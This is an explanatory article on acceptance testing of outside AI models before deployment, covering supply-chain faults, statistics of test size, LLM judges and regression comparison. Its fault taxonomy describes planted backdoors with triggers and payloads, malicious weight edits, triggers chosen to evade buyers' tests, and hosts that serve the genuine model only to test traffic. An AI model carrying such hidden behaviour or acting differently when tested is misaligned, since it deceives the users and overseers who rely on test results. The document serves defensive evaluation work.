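# Behavioral acceptance testing of third-party AI models before deployment

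## What an acceptance test checks, and what can be wrong with an outside model

Acceptance testing is the checking an organization does before it puts someone else's AI model into its own product. The term comes from engineering and software contracting, where a buyer tests delivered goods against an agreed list before paying for them. An AI model must pass a set of behavioral checks, in which people run it on chosen inputs and judge its outputs. They judge outputs because a language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, which are hard to interpret. Verma and Patel point out in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that malicious logic does not show up there as readable strings or functions.

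Suppose a company that sells invoicing software to small firms wants an assistant inside the product to answer customers' support questions and write short scripts that move data in and out of the system. Training a model from scratch would cost far too much, so one of its engineers looks on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The engineer finds a well-known laboratory's model that volunteers have trained further on programming and support conversations and compressed to fit on a single graphics card. Its page shows good benchmark scores. Somebody at the company now has to decide whether to give it to customers.

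The candidate is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it. This is less than open source, which under the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires an account of the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes with one. The company can therefore run the model as often as it likes without knowing what data it was trained on.

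### How common outside models are

*Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives the broadest figure, from a survey that the research firm SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026. Of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Only 51% of the open-model users ran them in production, or about 40% of all respondents.

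Traffic has shifted to open-weight models faster than that. A gateway is a service that passes requests from applications to many different models, so its owner can count the tokens (the word-pieces that models read and write) each model handles. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 11% of the tokens on the company's gateway in April and 36% in July. By October the share had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026). In a similar index from Databricks, a data company whose gateway serves thousands of enterprises, the share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026).

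In June, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens at Vercel, but Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production. The Vercel count also covers only four laboratories that serve their own open models, so it misses copies that companies run on their own machines, as the invoicing company is considering. Download counts don't reliably fill that gap, because automated pipelines inflate them and a large deployment can register as a single download, as Lambert and Brand (2026) warn in *The ATOM Report*. They count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026 and 723 million of American ones. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise". The level of adoption is therefore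 uncertain, but every series shows it rising.

Companies also change models often. On Vercel's gateway, 81% of July's tokens ran on models that had not been there six months earlier, and three in five of the heavier-using teams changed at least a quarter of their model mix within a month. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November the half-life of a model on the gateway was about six weeks. A company that spends three months on an acceptance test may finish after most users have switched to another model, and it will need to repeat the test for the next one.

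### What arrives, and what happened to it on the way

A downloaded model is a folder of files, and the weights take up nearly all of the space. The folder also contains a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. A chat template turns a conversation into the single string the model reads, with markers for who is speaking. A settings file holds defaults, such as how much randomness to use in choosing the next token and when to stop. A mistake in any of these small files can make a model with good weights perform badly. For example, if the company runs the model with the wrong chat template, it receives conversations in a format it wasn't trained on, and its answers may ramble or never end.

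If the company instead rents the model through an API, sending text over the internet and getting text back, the hosting provider keeps all of these files and can change them.

Many downloads do not come straight from the laboratory that did the main training. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Much of the adapting and re-uploading is the work of individuals and small groups, who now steer a good part of what ordinary users can run. The published model that such a copy supposedly started from is its base model. What people do to a base model falls mostly under three terms:

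- A fine-tune is a model that somebody made by training a base model further on additional data.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, with no further training.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 14 billion parameters takes about 28 gigabytes; at 4 bits it takes about 7.

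Quantization rounds almost every number in a model, so a quantized copy is a slightly different model, even when nobody meant to change how it behaves. Hosting providers may quantize a model to serve it more cheaply, put their own instructions ahead of the user's, or swap in a new version under the old name.

The invoicing company's candidate is the laboratory's release after fine-tuning and quantization. Hugging Face records this lineage in a tag that names the parent model, the same tag Lambert and Brand use to count derivatives. Uploaders supply the tag themselves, so it does not prove that the weights descend from the model it names.

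### Five kinds of fault

Many faults are accidental. Quantization may make the model worse at arithmetic, a merge may produce answers that never end, or somebody may package the wrong template. Microsoft notes in a post on detecting backdoors that benign failures can also resemble a planted backdoor, with the model behaving normally in most cases and differently under specific conditions. Nobody is hiding these faults, so a varied set of ordinary tests tends to reveal them.

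A model may also differ from its label, sometimes through a careless upload and sometimes for financial gain. An uploader can put a famous name on a small, old model, and a hosting provider can charge for a large model while serving a cheaper one.

An outside model may also have weak or missing safeguards, the trained habits that should make the invoicing assistant refuse to help with fraud or ignore instructions hidden in an uploaded invoice. Further training can weaken safeguards unintentionally, and some uploaders remove them on purpose and advertise the fact. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, notes that users can get around the safeguards that remain by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it (wording a request so that the refusal fails). It adds that nobody can recall a model once its weights have been released.

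The fourth kind is planted conditional behavior, or a backdoor, which somebody puts in a model and which appears only under a chosen condition. The condition is called the trigger and can be a word, a phrase, a date or a topic. The behavior it sets off is called the payload. Verma and Patel give the example of a vision model that reads road signs correctly, except that it reports a speed limit of 85 when a stop sign has a particular yellow sticker on it. The invoicing assistant might write sound scripts for everybody except the customers of one bank, whose scripts would send a copy of each payment somewhere else.

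The last kind is a deliberate weight edit, which directly changes a small part of a model's weights to alter one fact or behavior. For example, an attacker could make the assistant recommend a malicious imitation of a software library for reading PDF files. Such an edit needs no secret trigger because it takes effect whenever the subject comes up, but it changes so little that scores on everything else may hardly move.

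Someone who plants a backdoor or maliciously edits a model's weights expects the buyer to test it. They know that buyers run benchmarks and well-known attacks, so they can run the same tests first and choose a trigger, or a fact to alter, that those tests are unlikely to cover. A dishonest hosting provider can likewise watch for traffic that looks like a test and answer it with the genuine model. Accidental faults are not designed to evade tests, and weak safeguards usually aren't either. The opponent in the case of weak safeguards is usually a customer who attacks the finished product and had no part in making the weights.

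How much a pass is worth depends on whether the faults of concern are accidental or planted. If the invoicing company takes its test cases from questions its customers ask, it will run into accidental faults about as often as the customers would. But passing those cases is weak evidence that the model is free of a fault that an attacker placed with the test in mind.

### Malicious code and poisoned weights

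Scanning the downloaded files for malware is separate from behavioral testing. Microsoft divides a language model into its weights and the code that turns them into outputs, and an attacker can tamper with either. Tampered code is ordinary malware. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run a program when the file loads, so an attacker may control the machine before the model produces any output. Scanners are the first defense. Choosing safetensors, a format that stores the weights without executable code, also helps.

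Poisoned weights contain no program, so even a good malware scanner has nothing to find in them. The model has learned a conditional instruction during training, and the harm lies in what it later writes. The best-known count in the field, which Verma and Patel repeat from the security company JFrog, is of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face. That count does not show how many models have poisoned weights.

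EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration, falls between the two. It hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights with minimal effect on the model's performance. The weights only stored the malware, and other software would have to extract and run it. Behavioral tests would miss the malware, just as a malware scan misses a backdoor, so an organization that downloads a model needs both kinds of check. The scan has to come first because testing a model's behavior requires loading it.

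### Levels of access

The behavioral checks a tester can run depend on how much of the model the tester can access. These checks often use reference outputs, which are stored answers or scores from a trusted run that testers compare with those from a new run. They also often include a red-team pass, a limited round of deliberate attacks on the model to see which safeguards fail.

| Access | What the tester has | Checks this makes possible |
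|---|---|---|
| API, text only | The model's answer to any prompt | Task tests, comparison with reference outputs, red-team passes, and rough checks of identity over many samples |
| API with token probabilities | Also the probability of each next token, often only for the likeliest few | Finer comparison with a trusted copy, so that small differences show up in fewer queries |
| Full weights | The files, on the tester's own machine | Repeatable runs of a fixed version, inspection of internal activity, and searches for unknown triggers that depend on it |
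| Full weights and a trusted base model | Also the original from which the copy should descend | Subtraction of one set of weights from the other, and side-by-side runs on the same inputs |

Having the model files, rather than only API access, matters most when testing for hidden behavior. For example, the backdoor scanner that Microsoft describes needs the files, so it does not work on a model behind an API.

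Our invoicing company can easily reach the bottom row by downloading the base model from the laboratory's own account. How much it learns from the comparison depends on how the volunteers changed the model. If someone had edited only a few weights, subtracting one model's weights from the other's would reveal just those edits. After a full fine-tune, nearly every weight may differ for legitimate reasons, and quantization adds rounding differences, so a difference proves little by itself.

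A company that rents an open-weight model through an API falls in one of the upper rows. But unlike a company that rents a closed model, it can download the published weights, run them itself and use the outputs as a reference for judging the provider.

### One organization's checklist

The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* is a working example of such checks, for people who want to use these models with University data or systems. Much of it concerns origin and files. Before downloading, staff look into the publisher's history, read the model card (the accompanying description), trace the base model, check the licence and record the exact version. They must not let a production system fetch whatever version is latest. Before testing, they compare the files' checksums (short fingerprints of the contents) with those at the original source. They also run a malware scanner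 called ModelScan and search public databases for incidents involving the model or its relatives. They should not treat high download numbers as evidence of safety.

The first run takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment without production credentials or sensitive data. Under a single heading on behavioral testing, the University of Oxford calls for a defined evaluation set that covers jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions smuggled in through text the model reads), unsafe output, invented facts, bias and leaks of sensitive data. Testers add misuse cases that fit the intended use, such as a customer of the invoicing company trying to get another firm's invoices out of the assistant. They save every prompt and result.

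Approval depends on three questions, and a "no" to any of them pauses the process. Can staff trace where the model came from and what it was trained on? Has it behaved acceptably in tests that reflect real use, including adversarial ones? Is there a named owner, a documented version and a review date? Read literally, the question about training data could stop all sixteen releases in the Mozilla comparison, so somebody has to decide how much disclosure is enough.

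The saved prompts and fixed versions are the most useful part for later testing because they let the next tester repeat the run. A matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the publisher uploaded, not that the publisher was honest. Nothing on the list has testers compare the model's answers with those of its base model or search for hidden triggers. If the volunteers behind the invoicing company's candidate had planted a backdoor and kept a tidy account with matching checksums, the testers would find the backdoor only if they happened to hit the trigger.

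## How many tests are enough: the statistics of passing or failing a model

In an acceptance test, testers see a model's answers to a few hundred or a few thousand prompts and must judge from this sample how it will handle the millions it may receive later. They can use mostly old and simple mathematics to calculate how far a sample of a given size can mislead them.

### What a run without failures proves

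Suppose the invoicing company draws 1,000 questions at random from its customers' past requests, and the candidate never leaks another firm's data in its answers. If the model leaks at a rate p, one test misses the leak with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

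(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model leaks nothing in n tests, the 95% upper limit on its leak rate is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients. For 1,000 tests with no leaks, the limit is 0.3%. A model that leaked at that rate would do so about 150 times in 50,000 conversations, yet would pass the test one time in twenty.

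Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a faulty model produces no failures at all:

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The 520-test column matches AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, testers need 299 prompts for a failure rate of 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. If the company adds a safety filter behind the model, it can't multiply the upper bounds on their two failure rates, because the filter may fail on the same prompts as the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that if failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately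 gives no better bound than testing the whole system.

The bound holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. If a model fails on a kind of request that almost never appears in the test but makes up most of the traffic in use, a clean run of any length puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary traffic, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send. The invoicing company's sample, by contrast, represents honest customers but not attackers.

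Testers also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred attacking messages, adapting each to the last reply, has completed one trial. That trial may still provide more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so if it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Fixed prompts would need about 4,400 answers, all harmless, to do the same if the unsafe model's harm rate were 0.1% and the acceptable one's 0.05%. A campaign that broke 90% of both kinds would not help testers distinguish them, despite its high success rate.

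### Telling a regression from noise

Many checks have no result that clearly counts as a pass. Suppose a company wants to know whether compressing a model damaged it. On 1,000 questions with known answers, the base model gets 800 right and the compressed copy gets 784.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error describes how much a score would vary from one draw to another. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.3 points here. If each model had answered a separate set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, so a fall of 1.6 points could easily be noise.

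The same reasoning gives the number of questions needed to detect a real fall of size δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / δ²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 80% to 79%, the variance is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21, or 0.326, and δ² is 0.0001. Each model must therefore answer about 25,600 questions, more than most benchmarks contain.

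But the two models answered the same questions, and that helps a great deal. Suppose their results line up like this:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base right | 762 | 38 |
| Base wrong | 22 | 178 |

The 940 questions on which they agree don't show which is better, so McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 60 disagreements. If the copy is no worse, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, and 38 or more would go against the copy only 2.6% of the time. The fall that looked like noise is therefore fairly good evidence of damage.

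In a paired comparison, the variance in the formula is roughly the share of questions on which the models disagree. Detecting the one-point fall takes about 7,800 shared questions if they disagree on 10%, and about 3,100 if they disagree on 4%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The reduction should be larger for a compressed copy and its base, which usually agree more than unrelated models do. Kotawala also shows that testers who apply a standard adjustment for pairing to the output of any of three common formulas and tools get half the correct number.

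*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used an exact one-sided McNemar test to compare versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. Storing part of the model's working memory at 8-bit precision lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, and chance alone would produce a fall that large about twice in 100,000 tries. Rerunning the unmodified model with the same command flipped 1.3% of its scores between right and wrong. Changes of software or hardware that should make no difference flipped up to 2.8%, because small rounding errors build up during the computation. The test flagged none of these reruns, because the flips went about equally in both directions. A count of flips is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless most of them are from right to wrong.

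A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally good, since a small test misses most real differences. In the invoicing example, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.1 to 3.1 points. This is good evidence of some damage, but if the company can tolerate a loss of up to 2 points, it can't tell whether the damage is acceptable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets in advance how large a difference still counts as equivalent. It also compares a model with itself to check for false alarms.

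### Repeated runs and related prompts

Language models' output is usually partly random, so testers often run each prompt several times. Ten runs of each of 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent tests, because a model that handles a prompt well once will probably handle it well again.

The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 1,000 runs count as about 182. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%. Kaur calls this a rough approximation and prefers a statistical model that includes the correlation directly, but both methods raise the limit.

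Paraphrases, translations and prompts built from one template cause the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Testers can avoid this mistake by treating each passage or original prompt as the unit when they calculate uncertainty.

Testers should also report whether they counted prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four problem cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that caused problems but not the share of problem responses, which is what users would experience.

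Repeated runs reduce the noise from a model's own randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise caused by the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, the models' randomness is typically the larger source of noise, so averaging over repeated runs helps. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the results by question and averaging over runs together reduce the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

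Repeating the same questions does not make up for questions the test left out. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer normally needs the second, which has wider error bars. Miller advises against turning down the randomness setting to get steadier scores, because that changes the behavior under test. The invoicing company should test at the setting its product will use.

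### Testing many conditions at once

An acceptance test may cover twenty languages, topics or kinds of misuse, with a separate comparison for each. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, a model with nothing wrong has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons each p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed) must be 0.25% or lower. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, which suits a first screen that people will follow up. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies either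 Holm's method or the Benjamini-Hochberg method to every comparison, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

These corrections make real regressions harder to detect. Kübler and colleagues partly avoid the problem by combining benchmarks into a single decision. Pooling all the flips works best when a model has become slightly worse on every task. If the damage is confined to one task, a test based on the largest single drop works best.

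Zero-failure limits need a correction too. If the company runs 1,000 tests in each of twenty categories without a failure and wants 95% confidence in all twenty limits together, it should replace the 3 in the rule of three with about 6, which raises each limit from 0.3% to about 0.6%.

### When another model does the grading

The invoicing company may use a second language model to grade the 10,000 answers, so that nobody has to read them all. This judge will sometimes miss failures and sometimes flag good answers. Its sensitivity is the share of failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes.

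Suppose 1% of the answers are failures, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of good answers. It will report a failure rate of 0.9% + 2.97%, or about 3.9%. Most of that figure is the judge's own error. If testers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

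The correction gives 1% with these numbers, as it should. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate sensitivity and specificity from examples that people have also labelled, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. In one of their cases, with a fairly weak judge, about 200 labelled examples gave an interval just under 10 points wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

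Even a good AI judge can be too error-prone to measure rare failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if two comments from scientific reviews were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors on the 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-alarm rate from under 1% to about 9%, which is too wide a range for measuring a failure rate of 0.3%. Having people read every flagged answer is usually better, because it removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed failures.

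A judge can miss many failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognized only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents handling transactions, and concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. If human labels show that a judge catches a share s of failures, the upper bound from the rule of three becomes 3/(s × n), where n is the number of answers tested. If the judge catches one in five failures and flags none of 1,000 answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

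Results also vary with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored both were 53% to 70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology. Collecting more answers from the same judge doesn't fix this, so testers should try a second judge and a second wording on at least part of the sample.

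### Why most flagged models may be clean

A detector's false alarms matter most when the fault it detects is rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector flags every backdoored model but also 2% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it flags all 100 backdoored ones and 1,998 clean ones, so only about 5% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, since nobody knows how common poisoned weights are. If they are rarer, the share of flags that are correct falls further. For half the flags to be correct at one in 1,000, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,000 clean controls (models trained in the same way but without the planted behavior) with no false alarms. Training that many language models is expensive. A medical example in *The First Positive* shows how much a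 small false-positive rate matters. For a condition that affects one person in 250,000, a test's predictive value is 100% if it has no false positives, but 4.9% if its false-positive rate is 1 in 13,000.

A flag from such a detector is a reason to investigate. A second test with the same 2% false-positive rate would raise the share of correct flags to about 71%, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. That is a strong assumption, because an unusual but harmless fine-tune may trigger both. A clean result can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If a detector catches half of all backdoors, passing the test raises the chance that a model is clean only from 99.9% to about 99.95%.

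### Setting the threshold before testing

Testers can wrongly accept a bad model or wrongly reject a good one, and the usual 5% significance level limits the chance of only one of these errors. McNemar's test starts from the assumption that the copy is no worse, so the 5% level limits wrong rejections. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) start by assuming that the failure rate is at or above a set tolerance, and they accept the model only if the data are strong evidence against this. The 5% level then limits wrong acceptances, even when an imperfect judge supplies most of the labels. The invoicing company might reasonably use the first approach for small losses of accuracy and the second for leaks between customers.

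Costs determine how much evidence is enough. Kaur's rule is to accept a model when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than the cost of a wrong rejection divided by the cost of a wrong acceptance. If a leaky assistant would cost the company ten times as much as turning down a sound one, the company should accept only when those odds are 1 to 10 or lower. If it starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the model fails on 1% of requests rather than an acceptable 0.5%, it needs about 180 prompts with no failures to cut the odds by the required factor of 2.5. With even starting odds and a wrong acceptance a hundred times as costly as a wrong rejection, Kaur's figure is 915 prompts. For failure rates ten times lower, it is 9,204.

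The company should write down these numbers, the prompts and the grading method before it sees any results. Otherwise testers may be tempted to loosen the threshold after a disappointing score, particularly when a product launch is waiting. Retesting also makes it easier for a bad model to pass. A model with only a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a better than even chance of passing at least once in fourteen. Testers who check results as they arrive and stop when they choose also need a stricter threshold, about twice as high in Kotawala's leaderboard analysis.

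The written plan also needs a rule for a single failure. One failure in 1,000 independent tests raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 0.47%. That may be acceptable if the failure is a clumsy answer, but not if it is a leaked invoice. If the engineers fix the fault and test again, they need new prompts, because they have adjusted the model to the old ones.

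## Regression against reference outputs, and the ordinary faults it finds

A regression test compares a model's results with reference outputs, much as programmers test software after a change to check that what used to work still does. For a third-party model, the reference may be answers from the developer's own service, answers from a copy the testers run, or the developer's published scores. Many of the differences come from how the model was set up rather than from its weights.

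### The procedure

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used a short version of this test when it evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the model on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings for randomness, context length, reasoning and the system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation). It then reproduced the score that DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A badly configured model would probably have scored lower, so CAISI could attribute poor results on its other tests to the model rather than to its configuration.

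A company that is building a product needs a fuller version:

1. Choose prompts that use every feature the product depends on, including long documents, conversations of many turns and calls to other software.
2. Record trusted results for those prompts, along with the exact model version and settings.
3. Run the candidate in the intended serving setup, with the hardware, software, precision and limits that customers will get.
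4. Compare the two sets of results, using a tolerance chosen in advance.
5. Trace each large difference to its cause by changing one thing at a time.

The invoicing company's candidate is a fine-tuned and quantized copy, so its answers should differ from the base model's. The company can still test its servers by first running the laboratory's original release on them and trying to reproduce a published score. If the volunteers also uploaded their fine-tune at full precision, the company can then test the quantization by comparing the quantized copy with that version.

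A model's score can differ from a published one even when nothing is faulty. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', which CAISI attributes to differences in system prompts, token budgets and scaffolding (the program that lets a model take actions). Scores are easier to reproduce on tests that need little surrounding software, such as GPQA-Diamond.

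### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

At each step, a language model scores every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice among them is. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers.

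The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format whose values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 one by one gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and the result rounds back down.

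The order varies mostly because a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits up the sums. On a shared service, that size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. The company Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), found this varying load to be the main reason that hosted models give inconsistent answers. Changing the type or number of graphics processors (GPUs) also reorders the sums.

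These errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The answers diverged at that word, and each run generated the rest of its answer from different preceding text.

Long chains of reasoning contain many near-ties. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the twelve combinations, compared with about 1 point on the larger MATH500 test. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

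They therefore recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who relies on a single run at temperature zero, and several runs at a nonzero temperature for everyone else. The second option is usually better for an acceptance test, since few products run at 32 bits. A company that runs its own model can also use software, described by Karvonen and colleagues, that does its arithmetic the same way at any batch size, so outputs repeat exactly as long as the hardware and programs stay the same.

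### Four ways of comparing

Exact matching is the simplest comparison, but one flipped near-tie between tokens makes a whole answer fail. It works for very short outputs, such as a category label, and for setups that reproduce their outputs exactly. It also works for the string the chat template produces, which involves no model arithmetic and so should match the reference character for character.

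Token-probability comparison checks one position at a time. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the candidate first writes an answer at temperature zero. The tester then feeds the prompt and that answer through a trusted copy of the model, which shows the token the copy would have chosen at each position after the same preceding text. Where the two differ, the tester calculates a gap:

gap = score of the trusted copy's preferred token − score of the candidate's token

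The scores are logits, the raw numbers the model converts into probabilities, and the gap between two tokens' scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the trusted copy gives its top token a probability of 46.65% and the candidate's token 46.64%, the gap is about 0.0002, which rounding easily explains. If the probabilities are 90% and 0.1%, the gap is 6.8 and something is probably wrong. Exact matching would count one mismatch in each case.

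Karvonen and colleagues average these gaps over many tokens, capping extreme values. The average separated models with 4-bit weights from correct ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method needs only text from the candidate, so it works on a rented API if the tester can download the weights. At higher temperatures, both sides must also use the same random seed, which the host has to allow.

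*Token Arena* (2026) compares whole probability distributions instead. It runs 1,024 fixed prompts at temperature zero and calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It averages the two directions of comparison and turns the result into a fidelity score:

fidelity = 100 × (1 − divergence / Z)

Z is a constant, set using separate data. A score of 99.5 or more counts as faithful, 95 to 99.5 as drifted, and anything lower as quantized or modified. These cut-offs depend on Z, so a tester with other prompts can't copy them. The method also needs token probabilities from the host, which many APIs don't provide. Testers can also use formal tests of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, mainly to check a model's identity.

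Task scoring marks each answer right or wrong and ignores harmless changes in wording. It measures what a buyer cares about, but it takes many more answers to detect a small change, and a low score does little to identify the cause.

Schema checks apply to tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software, for example to look up an invoice. A schema lists the arguments that a tool accepts and their types. A program can check that the call is valid JSON (a text format for structured data), that the tool exists and that no required argument is missing. These checks can't establish that the invoice number is correct. Testers also have to count missing calls, because a model that never calls a tool produces no invalid calls.

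### Setting tolerances

The tolerance should reflect how much outputs vary when the setup is correct. The tester runs the trusted model on every combination of hardware and software that the company considers acceptable, records the differences in output, and sets the tolerance just above nearly all of them.

Someone still has to decide how much difference from the reference outputs is acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues found that one Qwen model behaved noticeably differently under Hugging Face's software than under vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers. The largest differences were about as big as those caused by storing the model's working memory in 8-bit precision. The researchers did not count the Hugging Face runs as correct, because a tolerance wide enough to include them could have hidden the 8-bit change. They also suggest a simpler method, in which the tester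 makes the largest change the company would tolerate, measures its effect and flags anything with a larger one.

*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes a procedure for comparing task scores. The company runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference and gives the same tests to each hosting provider. The tests are 500 tool-calling tasks run three times, 250 hard academic questions run ten times, and 25 questions about long documents run ten times. The company reports each host's accuracy as a percentage of the reference accuracy, with a 95% interval that includes the uncertainty in both measurements. A host is within range if the interval includes 100%. A wide interval can include 100% even when the host is less accurate than the reference, so a buyer should also set a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy.

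Some checks should allow almost no deviation from the reference. On the same 4,000 requests, two official endpoints (addresses that applications send requests to) of the Chinese company Moonshot AI made 1,286 and 1,301 tool calls, all of them valid. The number of calls can evidently vary a little between sound setups, but even a few malformed calls deserve investigation.

### The common faults

| Fault | Usual cause | Visible symptom |
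|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing chat template | The serving software uses a generic template or leaves part of the right one out | The model rambles, ignores instructions or continues the user's message |
| Tokenizer mismatch | The tokenizer comes from another model or version, so its numbers stand for different tokens | Garbled text, or errors only around rare words and special markers |
| Wrong stop tokens | The settings omit the token that ends an answer, or include one that appears inside answers | The model writes the user's next message too, or stops halfway |
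| Lost reasoning text | The software deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
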